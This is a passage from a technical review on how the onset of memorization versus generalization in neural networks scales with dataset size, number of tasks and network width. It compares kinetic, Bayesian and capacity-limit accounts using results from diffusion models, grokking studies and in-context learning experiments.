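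In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) reach the linear law by a more general argument. They treat training as kernel regression, in which a fixed measure of similarity determines how learning at one input affects predictions at others. To memorize, the network needs a small correction around each training point that pulls nearby inputs towards it. The region around one point holds only $1/n$ of the noisy training data, so the slowest part of the correction takes a time of at least order $n/h^{q}$, where $q$ depends on the kernel (1 for one common type of network and 2 for random features). Simulations of networks with one hidden layer followed the predicted scaling, even when the hidden layer was also trained.

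### How close to linear the growth is

Favero and colleagues also tested the law on much larger networks. They trained a U-Net with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They defined the onset of memorization as the step at which the loss on held-out images rises above the training loss by a fixed amount. This onset step grew as a power of $n$ with an exponent close to one. A text model trained on 64 to 1,024 passages of Wikipedia gave a similar exponent, and the image generator Stable Diffusion also followed a linear law when they trained it further on subsets of up to 8,192 images.

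The CIFAR-10 law, fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 images, predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value. Over an eightfold extrapolation, an error of that size corresponds to a difference of only about 0.06 in the exponent, so the exponent can hardly have changed over this range.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, tested the law on images of 36 black or white pixels that obey a hidden rule. The pixels form groups, and each group must satisfy a parity condition, which makes the last pixel of the group predictable from the others. Since the rule is known exactly, one can check whether each generated image is valid and whether it is in the training set. Wang and colleagues defined the onset as the step at which copies reach 10% of the output. For a diffusion transformer, they found

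$$t_{\rm mem} \approx 35\,n^{1.14}.$$

Separate fits for the eight group sizes gave exponents from 1.05 to 1.25. By this fit, memorization of more than about 8,000 images would start after the million-step runs ended, so the exponent comes from smaller datasets. Near that limit, runs that are slow to memorize drop out of the fit, which would make the slope too shallow if this affects it at all.

A transformer like those used in language models, which generates pixels one at a time, gave an exponent of 0.97, and the exponents for individual group sizes ranged from 0.81 to 1.10. A larger version gave 1.06, but that estimate used only two dataset sizes per rule. The linear law therefore does not depend on adding and removing noise. The transformer result is perhaps the most relevant to the earlier experiments, because those networks also learned by predicting the next element of a sequence.

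In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained U-Nets on the same range of CIFAR-10 dataset sizes as Favero and colleagues. The curves before memorization coincided when the number of steps was divided by $n$, though Marion and Wu did not fit an exponent.

Marion and Wu also found that the onset time was inversely proportional to the batch size for batches of 16 to 128 images, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Favero and colleagues found almost no change between small batches and the full dataset. If the onset time were proportional to $n/B$ for every batch size, it would not depend on $n$ in full-dataset training, where $B = n$, and Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments rule this out. So the inverse relationship must fail for large batches or hold only for some optimizers. Marion and Wu used Adam, which adjusts the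 step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. Small batches make these gradients noisy, and Adam then makes less progress per step, which might explain at least part of the effect.

### From the first copies to the crossover

These experiments measure when copying starts, which is before the crossover time $t^*$. In Bonnaire and colleagues' width-32 network, trained on 1,024 faces, the first copies appeared after about 300,000 steps, but copies made up only 47% of the output after 1.62 million steps. If the crossover is when copies make up half the output, reaching it took more than five times as many steps as producing the first copies.

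The two times may also scale differently. Marion and Wu found that, once memorization had started, the share of copies rose more slowly for larger datasets, even after they divided the number of steps by $n$. The time to reach 50% copies would then grow faster than linearly with $n$. Bonnaire and colleagues divided each curve by its own final value, so their rescaled curves cannot confirm this or rule it out.

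Examples also differ in how soon the network reproduces them. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that diffusion models trained on an artificial grammar reproduced common kinds of example earlier than rare ones, even though each example appeared only once in the training set. The time until the first copies appear may therefore scale differently from the time needed to memorize most of the dataset.

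### Datasets that are too large or too small

Bonnaire and colleagues expect that a given network also has a largest dataset it can memorize, $n^*$. On larger datasets, the network has too few weights to represent the memorizing predictor, so it keeps generating new images however long it trains. $n^*$ corresponds to $K_2$, the capacity threshold for tasks.

They recorded the smallest dataset for which their U-Nets produced no copies after training for $t_{\rm gen}$, $3t_{\rm gen}$ and $8t_{\rm gen}$. This size increased with training time, as the linear law predicts. They did not measure $n^*$, which would have required training until the size stopped increasing.

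The run with 32,768 faces might be close to the limit, but it is hard to interpret. After 11 million steps, its training and test losses were still nearly equal. According to the linear law, copying should have started after about 10 million steps, and the losses usually separate before that. But the gap between them also shrinks as $n$ grows, so it may have been too small to see.

In the random-features network, the limit is $n^* = W$. Above it, the test loss stays slightly higher than the training loss even after unlimited training, so the particular training set still has some influence even though copying is impossible.

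With very small datasets, by contrast, networks can memorize before they generalize. Wang and colleagues found that the time to learn easy rules did not depend on $n$ but rose about tenfold with each extra pixel per group, from 1,000 steps for groups of two to 100,000 for groups of four. The rule hardly affected when memorization began. With groups of six, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorized them without learning the rule, while those trained on 4,096 to 16,384 images learned it. Favero and colleagues found the same with an artificial grammar. Networks trained on fewer than about 4,000 sentences produced valid sentences only by copying. The same kind of race sets the kinetic threshold $K_1$, but there the number of tasks matters instead of the number of examples.

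### Grokking and the critical dataset size

In the usual grokking experiment, a network learns a table of modular arithmetic, such as the sums $a + b$ modulo 113. This table has $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs, and the network trains on a fixed fraction of them. Accuracy soon reaches 100% on the training pairs, but stays low on the others for a long time and then rises abruptly. Power and colleagues described this in *Grokking* (2022) and reported that networks needed much more training to generalize when the training set was smaller. Later that year, *Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu and colleagues, described a critical dataset size below which a network memorizes without generalizing.

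Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation for such a limit in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Both strategies fit the training pairs perfectly, so the loss barely distinguishes them. But these networks are also trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours the strategy that can make equally confident predictions with smaller weights. A memorizing network needs larger weights for every extra pair it stores, while a network that has learned the arithmetic rule does not. At the critical training set size, $n_c$, the two strategies need equally large weights to make equally confident predictions. Weight decay favours memorization below $n_c$ and the rule above it.

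A rough sketch turns this into a law for the timing. Suppose the cost of memorizing is proportional to $n$, the cost of the rule is constant, and the speed of the replacement is proportional to the difference between them. The time to generalize is then

$$t_{\rm grok} \propto \frac{1}{n-n_c},$$

with a local slope of $-n/(n-n_c)$. This is $-2$ at twice the critical size and approaches $-1$ for much larger datasets.

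### Fits to the time of generalization

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time of generalization depends on the size of the training set. He trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using 30%, 50%, 70% or 97% of the pairs. He also varied the width, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, which gave 384 configurations. In 297 of them, the network reached 95% accuracy on the remaining pairs within 150,000 steps. The step at which it did so followed

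$$t_{\rm grok} \propto n^{-2.04},$$

with a standard error of 0.12 on the exponent. Doubling the training set thus makes generalization come about four times sooner. Addition and division gave similar exponents when fitted separately, $-1.95$ and $-2.12$.

This law predicts when the network generalizes, counted from the start of training. The delay after memorization is shorter and may scale differently. The fit leaves out 59 runs that ended before the network generalized. If most of these had small training sets, the true exponent is steeper than $-2.04$. The fitted exponent also averages over very different settings, and Kataria found that the amount of data mattered less when weight decay was strong.

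A power law has no critical dataset size, but Kataria's results do not rule one out. If the critical size is about 23% of the pairs, the sketch above predicts the same elevenfold change in the time to generalize between 30% and 97% of the pairs. The table gives the time to generalize under both laws, relative to the time with 97% of the pairs.

| Share of pairs used for training | Power law with exponent $-2.04$ | Law with a critical size of 23.3% |
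|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 11 | 11 |
| 25% | 16 | 43 |

The two laws' predictions differ by about 40% when the network trains on 50% of the pairs. Repeated runs of one configuration typically varied by about 8%, so comparing the medians at each training-set size, with the other settings held fixed, might be enough to distinguish the laws. Training on 25% of the pairs would be a much clearer test, but the runs would have to be longer.

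Several other fits from 2026 concern the weights instead of the dataset. In their simplest form, they assume that weight decay shrinks the weights at a steady rate after memorization until the network switches to the rule. If $V$ is the sum of the squared weights, it falls exponentially from its value at memorization, $V_{\rm mem}$, to a threshold $V_{\rm c}$, and the delay is

$$t_{\rm grok}-t_{\rm mem} \propto \frac{\log\left(V_{\rm mem}/V_{\rm c}\right)}{\text{learning rate}\times\text{weight decay}}.$$

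*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found that the delay rose with the logarithm of this ratio across seven moduli, with a correlation of 0.91. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) measured exponents of $-1.02$ for the learning rate and $-1.26$ for weight decay in one-layer transformers, while the formula predicts $-1$ for both. Kataria's exponents for the time of generalization were smaller in magnitude, at $-0.50$ and $-0.64$.

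Dataset size can affect the delay in this formula only through the two values of $V$, and the logarithm makes their influence weak. In 14 runs that Kataria examined, the weight vector was typically 0.31 to 0.54 times as long at generalization as at memorization. Across that range, the formula's delay changes by a factor of only 1.9, compared with the elevenfold effect of training-set size. More data probably also makes the weights shrink faster, which a constant decay rate does not allow for. Kataria did find that networks whose weights shrank faster generalized sooner.

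*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a different form, in which the delay depends exponentially on the length of the weight vector relative to a critical length. The critical length varies with the modulus, but the same exponent fits all the moduli tested, which span a factor of 1.7.

For large enough tasks, the delay between memorization and generalization may disappear. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted separate laws to the times of memorization and generalization, and predicted that networks of any size would show no delay above a modulus of about 168. At a modulus of 197, at least one run at each of 18 network widths generalized without delay. But when the experiment was extended to ten random starting points at one width, eight still produced a delay.

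### Why the effect of more data changes sign

Memorization gets harder as the number of training examples grows. When memorization comes second, this delays it. When it comes first, the added difficulty strengthens the pressure from weight decay to replace it, so the replacement happens sooner.

The training objective determines which strategy the network ends up with. In a diffusion model, the memorizing predictor has the lower loss, so training continues to move the network towards it after the network has learned to generalize. In modular arithmetic, both strategies fit the training pairs, and weight decay favours the rule when the training set is larger than $n_c$.

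Here, "cost" means time for diffusion models, because each example supplies $1/n$ of the gradient, but it means the size of the weights for modular arithmetic. The two need not grow with the same power of $n$, so an exponent of about 1 for diffusion models does not predict Kataria's $-2$, or vice versa.

Even in a single network, the time needed to memorize a dataset may not be linked to the size of the weights. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) measured how many passes through the data a classifier needed to reach 95% accuracy on its training set. This number fell with dataset size $n$ as $a + b/n$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants, so the classifier processed $an + b$ examples in total. Memorizing a larger dataset therefore took longer overall, but less than proportionally when the dataset was small. A larger dataset should still need larger weights, even when it takes hardly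 any longer to memorize.

Experiments with Wang and colleagues' parity rules could show both effects of a larger dataset in one type of network. With small groups of pixels, the network learned the rule first, and more data delayed memorization. With groups of nine or more, it memorized the training images and did not learn the rule within a million steps. Wang and colleagues trained these diffusion models without weight decay. If strong weight decay could make the rule replace memorization for the larger groups, a larger dataset should make that switch happen earlier.

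## How network width changes the crossover

Adding tasks or training examples gives a network more to memorize, while widening it adds units that it can use for memorization. The kinetic, Bayesian and capacity accounts all predict that a wider network switches to memorization sooner, but they differ on how this effect depends on the number of tasks, $K$.

### Where width enters each account

In the kinetic account, width changes the speed of learning. Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models began copying after a time proportional to $n/W$, where $n$ is the dataset size and $W$ is the width, so doubling the width halved this time at every dataset size. On a plot of log time against $\log n$, networks of different widths give parallel lines, because width changes the prefactor (the constant that multiplies the power law) but not the exponent. A switch that takes a time proportional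 to $K^{\nu}$ would behave the same way if width does not change $\nu$.

In the Bayesian fits of Wurgaft and colleagues, a wider MLP has a lower $\beta$, the parameter that converts program length into difficulty for the network. Suppose the memorizing program is so long that the length of the generalizing one can be neglected. If its length $S_M$ grows in proportion to $K$ and the loss gap stays constant, then

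$$t^* \propto S_M^{\,\beta/(1-\alpha)} \propto K^{\,\beta/(1-\alpha)},$$

so width changes the exponent.

In a hypothetical case with $S_M = 10{,}000$ bits and $\alpha = 0.4$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.7 divides $t^*$ by $10{,}000^{0.1/0.6}$, or about 4.6, and lowers the slope in $K$ from 1.33 to 1.17. With ten times as many tasks, the same change in $\beta$ divides $t^*$ by 6.8, so the lines for the two widths move apart as $K$ grows.

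The factor of 4.6 depends on the unit of program length. In bytes, $S_M$ is 1,250 and the factor is 3.3, unless the fitted constant $g$ changes to compensate. The slopes are the same in any unit, so they are better for comparing widths.

In the capacity account, width raises the limit $K_2$. If width changes nothing else, the wait before memorization is proportional to $(1-K/K_2)^{-\kappa}$. Raising the limit therefore barely changes the wait when $K$ is small, but shortens it greatly when $K$ is close to the old limit.

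The table shows how many times sooner a wider network would switch under each account. In the kinetic column, the wider network learns twice as fast. The Bayesian column uses the invented case, with ten bits per task. In the capacity column, $\kappa$ is 2 and $K_2$ rises from 7,000 to 14,000.

| Tasks ($K$) | Kinetic | Bayesian | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
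| 3,000 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 6.6 | only the wider network switches |

The size of each effect is arbitrary, but the way it changes with $K$ is not. A real network could also combine these effects. For example, widening it could both speed up learning and raise the limit.

Of these three effects, only the kinetic one comes from measured times, and Bonnaire and colleagues timed the first copies, which appear before the crossover. The change in $\beta$ comes from fits to the networks' predictions across many training times and task diversities. Wurgaft and colleagues plotted $t^*$ itself against $K$ for only one MLP width, 256 units. The evidence that width moves $K_2$ comes from a phase boundary in a simplified model, which marks the largest number of Markov chains at which memorizing was still beneficial.

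### Widening the MLP

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLP's hidden layer, and their appendix lists widths of 32, 256 and 512 units. They kept the embedding width, which is the number of entries in the vector that represents each input element, at 64. All these networks trained for 100,000 steps at the same learning rate.

Networks with wider MLPs memorized more. At a given training time, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing networks lay at a higher $K$. The Bayesian model reproduced this shift with a lower $\beta$, which fell exponentially as MLP width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

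If $\beta$ falls exponentially with width, every additional 100 units multiplies it by the same factor. Going from 32 to 256 units adds 224 units, and going from 256 to 512 adds 256, so the two steps should lower $\beta$ by similar percentages. If the first step lowered it by 20%, the second would lower it by about 23%. Under a power law, the second step would lower it by only 7%, because the width doubles in that step but grows eightfold in the first. Three widths are enough to distinguish these two laws, but they provide only a weak test of the exponential itself, which has two free parameters.

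The exponential is also hard to extrapolate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model penalizes the two programs equally and predicts that the network memorizes from the start at any $K$. No network can do this, because an untrained network can't yet carry out either program. Wurgaft and colleagues apply their model only once some mixture of the two ideal predictors describes the network well, which excludes an initial period of training. In a very wide network trained on few tasks, the crossover might fall within that period.

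The slope need not follow $\beta$ down to zero, because the length of the generalizing program matters more when $\beta$ is small. If that program has length $S_G$ and the loss gap is constant, the slope is

$$\frac{d\log t^*}{d\log K} = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{S_M^{\beta}}{S_M^{\beta}-S_G^{\beta}}.$$

With $S_G = 1{,}000$ bits in the invented case, lowering $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the slope from 1.58 to 1.46, instead of from 1.33 to 1.17. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope approaches $1/[(1-\alpha)\log(S_M/S_G)]$, which is 0.72 here. Width therefore still changes the exponent, but by less than it would if only $\beta$ mattered.

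The shift in the boundary does not by itself favour the Bayesian account, because faster learning could also produce it. If a wider MLP simply made the whole network learn twice as fast, and $t^*$ grew as $K^{1.33}$ at every width, the boundary in runs of fixed length would move to a $K$ about 1.7 times higher. A higher $K_2$ would move it in the same direction.

The shape of the switch can distinguish a lower $\beta$ from faster learning. If wider networks only learn faster, their curves should coincide with those of narrower ones once time is divided by $t^*$. A lower $\beta$ reduces the complexity difference $\Delta S$, which makes the switch more gradual. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\Delta S = 10$, the weight on memorizing rises from 10% to 90% between $0.66\,t^*$ and $1.39\,t^*$. In the earlier example, with $\Delta S = 5$, the same rise took place between $0.38\,t^*$ and $1.84\,t^*$. Wurgaft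 and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$ separately for each width, so their fits could in principle have attributed a pure gain in speed to $g$. Plotting the curves against $t/t^*$ would show whether they did. The existing runs should be enough for this wherever the crossover falls within the 100,000 steps.

### Wider embeddings make in-context learning last longer

Earlier results on model size suggest the opposite. In their 2023 experiments with handwritten characters, Singh and colleagues varied the depth and the embedding width of a transformer that normally had 12 layers and an embedding width of 64. Depth had no consistent effect. In-context learning faded at a similar rate at every depth, and its peak accuracy was lower with 18 layers than with 12. But with wider embeddings, in-context accuracy reached a higher peak and declined more slowly.

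In control experiments, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on sequences that only in-context learning could solve and others on sequences that required recall from the weights. Wider embeddings consistently improved recall but not in-context learning, which suggests that widening them mainly helps memorization. If so, all three accounts predict that wider networks should switch to recall sooner, yet wider networks kept using in-context learning for longer.

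Singh and colleagues' explanation is that the two strategies compete for room in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. A wider embedding gives this vector more entries, so both strategies can fit and improving recall does less damage to in-context learning. This is plausible, but the controls do not measure interference directly and may not detect small improvements in matching. Singh and colleagues' later work found that in-context learning faded because matching two different drawings was slightly less reliable than recall. If wider embeddings reduced this disadvantage a little, the fade could slow even without a consistent gain in the control runs.

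Singh and colleagues reported peak heights and rates of decline, with two runs per setting, but did not fit a crossover time, so their results do not give an exponent for the effect of width on $t^*$. A higher peak and a slower decline probably mean a later crossover, but how much later also depends on when the decline begins.

Other experiments in the same study help explain why widening the MLP might have the opposite effect. Singh and colleagues penalized large weights in one part of the network at a time. In-context learning lasted longer when they penalized the MLPs or the image encoder, but penalizing only the attention layers did not stop it from fading. They took this as evidence that the MLPs store much of what the network recalls. If so, a wider MLP would mostly help recall, while a wider residual stream would give both strategies more capacity.

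The tasks also differ, so separating the effect of the task from the effect of the layer would require widening the MLP and the embeddings separately on the same task.

### Width and the capacity limit

Gibson and colleagues used transformers with an embedding width of 64 and 256 hidden units in each MLP. The estimate of $K_2 \approx 7{,}000$ applies only to this size. In their simplified model, the limit rose steeply with the number of entries in the task vector. The embedding width sets this number in a full transformer.

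This supports the idea that wider embeddings raise $K_2$, but it does not show how $t^*$ changes below the limit. Because the runs were finite, widening could raise the measured limit partly by speeding up learning.

In a related experiment, Gibson and colleagues trained full transformers at several embedding widths for 100,000 steps, then tested what a linear decoder could extract from the task vector. At each width, the task vector strongly encoded the chain's identity only if the number of chains was small enough. A storage limit would produce this pattern, but so would memorization that was still incomplete when training ended.

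Widening the embeddings can also give the network a new way to generalize. In one experiment, Gibson and colleagues disabled the usual matching circuit by forcing the second attention layer to average over the whole sequence. With an embedding width of about 100, the transformer still went through all four strategies, because the task vector was large enough to support generalizing, as in the simplified model.

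Comparing embedding widths of 64 and 128 could thus involve two different switches. Memorization replaces a matching circuit in the narrower network, whereas in the wider one the same circuit might first generalize and later memorize. It is unclear whether wide transformers generalize this way when the matching circuit is available, but if they do, capacity alone would not explain a change in $t^*$.

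### Width also changes the learning speed

Even at the same nominal learning rate, a wider network may learn faster. Consider a hidden layer of $W$ units with activities $h_i$ and output weights $a_i$, so that its output is

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{W} a_i h_i.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate and $e$ the error signal, one step of gradient descent changes $a_i$ by $\varepsilon e h_i$. The output for the same input therefore changes by

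$$\Delta f = \varepsilon e\sum_{i=1}^{W} h_i^2,$$

which is proportional to $W$ if the typical activity stays the same. Doubling the width then has the same effect on the output as doubling the learning rate.

The result depends on the parameterization, or how the network's formula scales its weights. Dividing the output by $\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the network's width, makes each weight change $\sqrt{W}$ times less and makes a given change in a weight affect the output $\sqrt{W}$ times less. Together, these effects cancel the growth with $W$, as in Bonnaire and colleagues' random-features model.

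The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly $\varepsilon$ whatever the size of the gradient, so without the scaling factor, the output still changes in proportion to $W$. Dividing the output by $\sqrt{W}$ makes the change proportional to $\sqrt{W}$. So the choice of parameterization and optimizer alone can make the learning time fall as $1/W$, fall as $1/\sqrt{W}$ or stay the same.

In the diffusion experiments, the memorization time and the time at which good new images appeared both fell as $1/W$, as one would expect if wider networks simply learned everything faster. The ratio of the two times depends on $n$ but not on $W$. The $1/W$ scaling might therefore be only weak evidence about how width affects memorization in particular.

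This correction does not work when only one part of the network gets wider. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, the attention layer stayed the same size while the MLP grew from 32 to 512 units, which could make the MLP's output change up to 16 times faster per step. The true factor is hard to know because the networks also normalize their activities, which change during training. But if the MLP does most of the memorizing, its faster learning could explain some of the extra memorization attributed to a weaker complexity penalty in the Bayesian model. Repeating the sweep with the MLP's learning rate scaled as $1/W$ would test this. If $\beta$ still fell by the same amount, the case for a weaker penalty would be much stronger.

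Learning speed is less likely to explain the 2023 results with wider embeddings. Singh and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every network size, so the wider networks probably learned faster, if anything. That should have made their in-context learning fade sooner, but it faded more slowly.

Initialization also affects the speed. Gibson and colleagues found that the matching strength behind bigram inference depends on a product of several weight matrices. Gradient descent changes the simplest such product, $uv$, at a rate proportional to $u^2+v^2$, so doubling both starting values makes it change four times as fast at first. When Gibson and colleagues raised the initial scale of the embedding and attention weights in a two-layer network, the matching strength grew much faster. With very small initial weights, the matching strength no longer followed their simple growth law.

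The standard initialization makes the variance of the weights inversely proportional to the embedding width. If an experimenter kept the variance fixed and made the embeddings four times as wide, the initial weights would be twice as large as under the standard rule. The wider network could then start generalizing sooner just because of its initialization. This would affect the kinetic threshold $K_1$ and the start of the wait for memorization, even if $K_2$ stayed the same.

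### Why parameter count is not enough

Results for MLP width and embedding width are easy to confuse when a plot shows only the total number of weights. Ignoring small terms, a transformer layer with embedding width $d$ and MLP width $W$ has

$$4d^2 + 2dW$$

weights. The first term is for attention and the second for the MLP. In the one-layer networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on urns, $d$ is 64, so widening the MLP from 32 to 512 units increases this total from about 20,000 to 82,000. The MLP becomes 16 times as wide, but the layer has only four times as many weights.

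Widening the embeddings to 83 and the MLP to 332 would also give a layer about 82,000 weights. That layer would have a wider residual stream but a narrower MLP than one with an embedding width of 64 and 512 MLP units. The two sets of experiments suggest that MLP width favours memorization and embedding width helps preserve in-context learning. If so, the two networks could have quite different crossover times despite having about the same number of weights.

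## Whether measured exponents can tell the accounts apart

The three accounts differ most clearly in how steeply the crossover time $t^*$ rises with the number of tasks $K$. The table gives the local slope of $\log t^*$ against $\log K$ under each account, and how much of each value comes from the original paper.

| Account | Local slope | What the paper derives | What the paper measures or fits | What the slope also assumes |
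|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (Nguyen and Reddy) | $\nu \approx 0.7$, constant well above $K_1$ | How copying slows memorization | $\nu$, from MLPs trained on their own | Memorization curves coincide when time is divided by $K^{\nu}$ |
| Bayesian (Wurgaft and colleagues) | $\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{d\log\Delta S}{d\log K}-\frac{d\log\Delta L}{d\log K}\right)$, typically above 1 and rising as the loss gap closes | The formula for $t^*$ | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$, from the networks' predictions | Values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the paper does not list |
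| Capacity (Gibson and colleagues) | $\frac{\kappa K}{K_2-K}$, from near 0 to infinity | No formula for the wait | $\kappa \approx 2$ and $K_2 \approx 7{,}000$, from waiting times | The offset in the fit and the time to form bigram inference are negligible |

None of the three papers compares these laws on the same runs.

### A curved law over a short range

Suppose the capacity law holds exactly, with $K_2 = 7{,}000$ and $\kappa = 2$, and an experimenter measures the wait at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. The average slopes between neighbouring points are 0.23, 0.53 and 1.47. Someone with only the last two points would find faster-than-linear growth and might take it for the Bayesian law. A straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.72, almost exactly the kinetic prediction, and every point is within 27% of the line.

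The two wrong readings also give bad forecasts. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 tasks multiplies the true wait by 9, but the line through the last two points predicts a factor of 1.8, and the line through all four predicts almost no increase.

Using local slopes instead of one overall fit helps, but requires precise times. If each time has an error of 20%, the slope between two points a factor of two apart is uncertain by about 0.4. The change from 0.23 to 0.53 would then be undetectable, and even the rise to 1.47 would be inconclusive.

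### Formulas that can imitate each other

More precise data would not solve everything, because the Bayesian formula can diverge too. With ideal predictors, this happens only as $K$ goes to infinity, but the best memorizing predictor that a network can actually implement may lose its advantage at a finite $K_2$. If the loss gap shrinks as $(K_2-K)^p$, the Bayesian formula gives a divergence with exponent

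$$\kappa = \frac{p}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $p = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, this is 1.7, which would be hard to tell from the fitted value of about 2.

For Markov chains, the gap between the ideal predictors changes too little to explain the divergence. A sequence of 256 states visits each of the ten states about 25 times. Estimating a state's ten transition probabilities from 25 visits adds about 5 nats to the generalizing predictor's loss, compared with a predictor that knows the chain, or about 50 nats per sequence over all ten states. Ideal bigram retrieval loses at most $\log K$, which is 4.9 nats for 128 chains and 8.9 for 7,000, so the gap shrinks only from about 46 nats to 42. With $\alpha = 0.4$, this would lengthen $t^*$ by roughly 16%. Gibson and colleagues also found that the losses of these two ideal strategies stay fairly stable over a broad range of $K$. If $t^*$ really diverges near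 7,000 chains, the cause must be a limitation of the network.

The imitation also works in the other direction. In the weighted average of two circuits that Gibson and colleagues describe, let $\vartheta$ be the weight on memorizing, and suppose that the memorizing circuit has already formed, so only $\vartheta$ has to change. If the two predictors are similar, the average gradient on training sequences gives

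$$\frac{d\vartheta}{dt} \approx 2\varepsilon\,(1-\vartheta)\,\Delta L,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate and $\Delta L$ is the loss gap per prediction. Moving $\vartheta$ from 0 to 1/2 takes a time of $\log 2/(2\varepsilon\,\Delta L)$. This is a purely kinetic model, with no prior and no complexity penalty, yet its crossover time grows without bound as the loss gap closes. The Bayesian formula has the same dependence on $\Delta L$ when $\alpha = 0$. A slope that rises as the gap closes is therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian account in particular.

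A constant slope of 0.7 would not rule out the Bayesian account either. If the loss gap is constant and the generalizing program is short, the Bayesian slope is $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, which equals 0.7 for $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.42$. The gradual switches in the urn experiments suggest that $\beta$ is well below 0.8, so $\beta = 0.42$ is quite possible.

### Exponents from different experiments

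The published numbers also come from experiments that differ in almost every respect.

| | Nguyen and Reddy | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Item-label pairs | Urns | Markov chains |
| Optimizer | Plain stochastic gradient descent | AdamW with a decaying learning rate | AdamW |
| Sequences per step | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Values of $K$ | 500 to 50,000 | Up to 512 | Up to 1,024 in the main runs |
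| What they timed | Memorization by an MLP alone | The step at which the network is equally close to both predictors | The wait until the loss falls below that of ideal bigram inference |

The last row matters because the start of a switch and its midpoint can follow different power laws in the same network. Suppose the Bayesian formula has $\alpha = 0.4$, a constant loss gap and a complexity difference $\Delta S$ that doubles from 5 to 10 when $K$ rises tenfold. The crossover time $t^*$ then has a slope of 0.5. But the switch becomes more abrupt as $\Delta S$ grows, so it starts later relative to its midpoint. The weight on memorizing reaches 5% at $0.23\,t^*$ when $\Delta S$ is 5, and at $0.56\,t^*$ when $\Delta S$ is 10. An experimenter who timed this early point would measure an average slope of 0.89.

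Wurgaft and colleagues define the midpoint through a relative distance,

$$d_{\rm rel} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the network and $d$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ. It is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor, 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor and 1/2 at the crossover. A network can also score 1/2 when it is far from both, as an untrained network might. This is one reason to exclude the start of training, which they did with a cutoff chosen by hand.

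The Markov-chain experiments could supply both kinds of time from the same runs. Gibson and colleagues saved each network at intervals during training and measured how far its predictions were from those of the four ideal strategies. The time at which a network is equally far from bigram inference and bigram retrieval would give a $t^*$ to compare with each waiting time. Networks that had already reached this point would need no new training.

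### Two mechanisms in one network

More than one account may be right. Speed and storage could both affect the late switch, just as Gibson and colleagues think they set $K_1$ and $K_2$ in one network. If the two effects multiply, $\nu$ is added to the capacity slope. With $\nu = 0.7$, $\kappa = 2$ and $K_2 = 7{,}000$, the total slope is close to the kinetic value for a few hundred chains, passes 1 at about 900 and reaches 1.5 at 2,000. Between 900 and 2,000 chains, a network governed only by kinetics and capacity would give the slope that one might expect from the Bayesian account.

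This network also provides only a narrow range for measuring a constant exponent. $K_1$ is about 94, so $K_2$ is only about 75 times as large. Memorization's head start distorts the slope near the lower end of this range, and the divergence dominates near the upper end. A useful test of the kinetic law would need a network whose two thresholds are further apart.

The memorization time $I_K$ that Nguyen and Reddy defined could show whether storage is limiting without timing the switch, because it is infinite if the memorizing part of the network runs out of capacity. They note that it can also diverge when item frequencies follow a Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 or less, because unlearned rare items then dominate the loss. The test therefore works best when every task is equally common, as in the urn and Markov-chain experiments. For Markov chains, one could apply it to a transformer whose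 matching circuit has been disabled, at values of $K$ above and below 7,000.

### One network and a wide range of tasks

The most direct test is to train one kind of network with one criterion over the widest possible range of $K$. The table shows how the wait would grow relative to its value at 1,000 chains. The kinetic column uses $\nu = 0.7$, the Bayesian column uses a constant slope of 1.5 as an example, and the capacity column uses the fitted values without the offset. The last column shows the product of the kinetic and capacity laws.

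| Chains ($K$) | Kinetic | Bayesian | Capacity | Kinetic and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.6 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| 6,000 | 3.5 | 15 | 36 | 126 |
| 8,000 | 4.3 | 23 | never switches | never switches |

At 2,000 chains, the capacity law predicts the shortest wait of the four laws, but at 6,000 it predicts a longer wait than the kinetic or Bayesian law. The runs with the most chains are therefore the ones worth doing, even if there are only a few of them.

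Gibson et al. and Wurgaft et al. both built their training sets so that each larger set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones. In such a sweep, this lets researchers follow the same 128 chains at every $K$ and see how much longer the network takes to memorize them when it has others to learn. A capacity limit should eventually leave some of them unmemorized, while under the kinetic account they should only take longer. But an unusual set of 128 chains would affect every point on the curve, so the whole sweep needs repeating with different chains.

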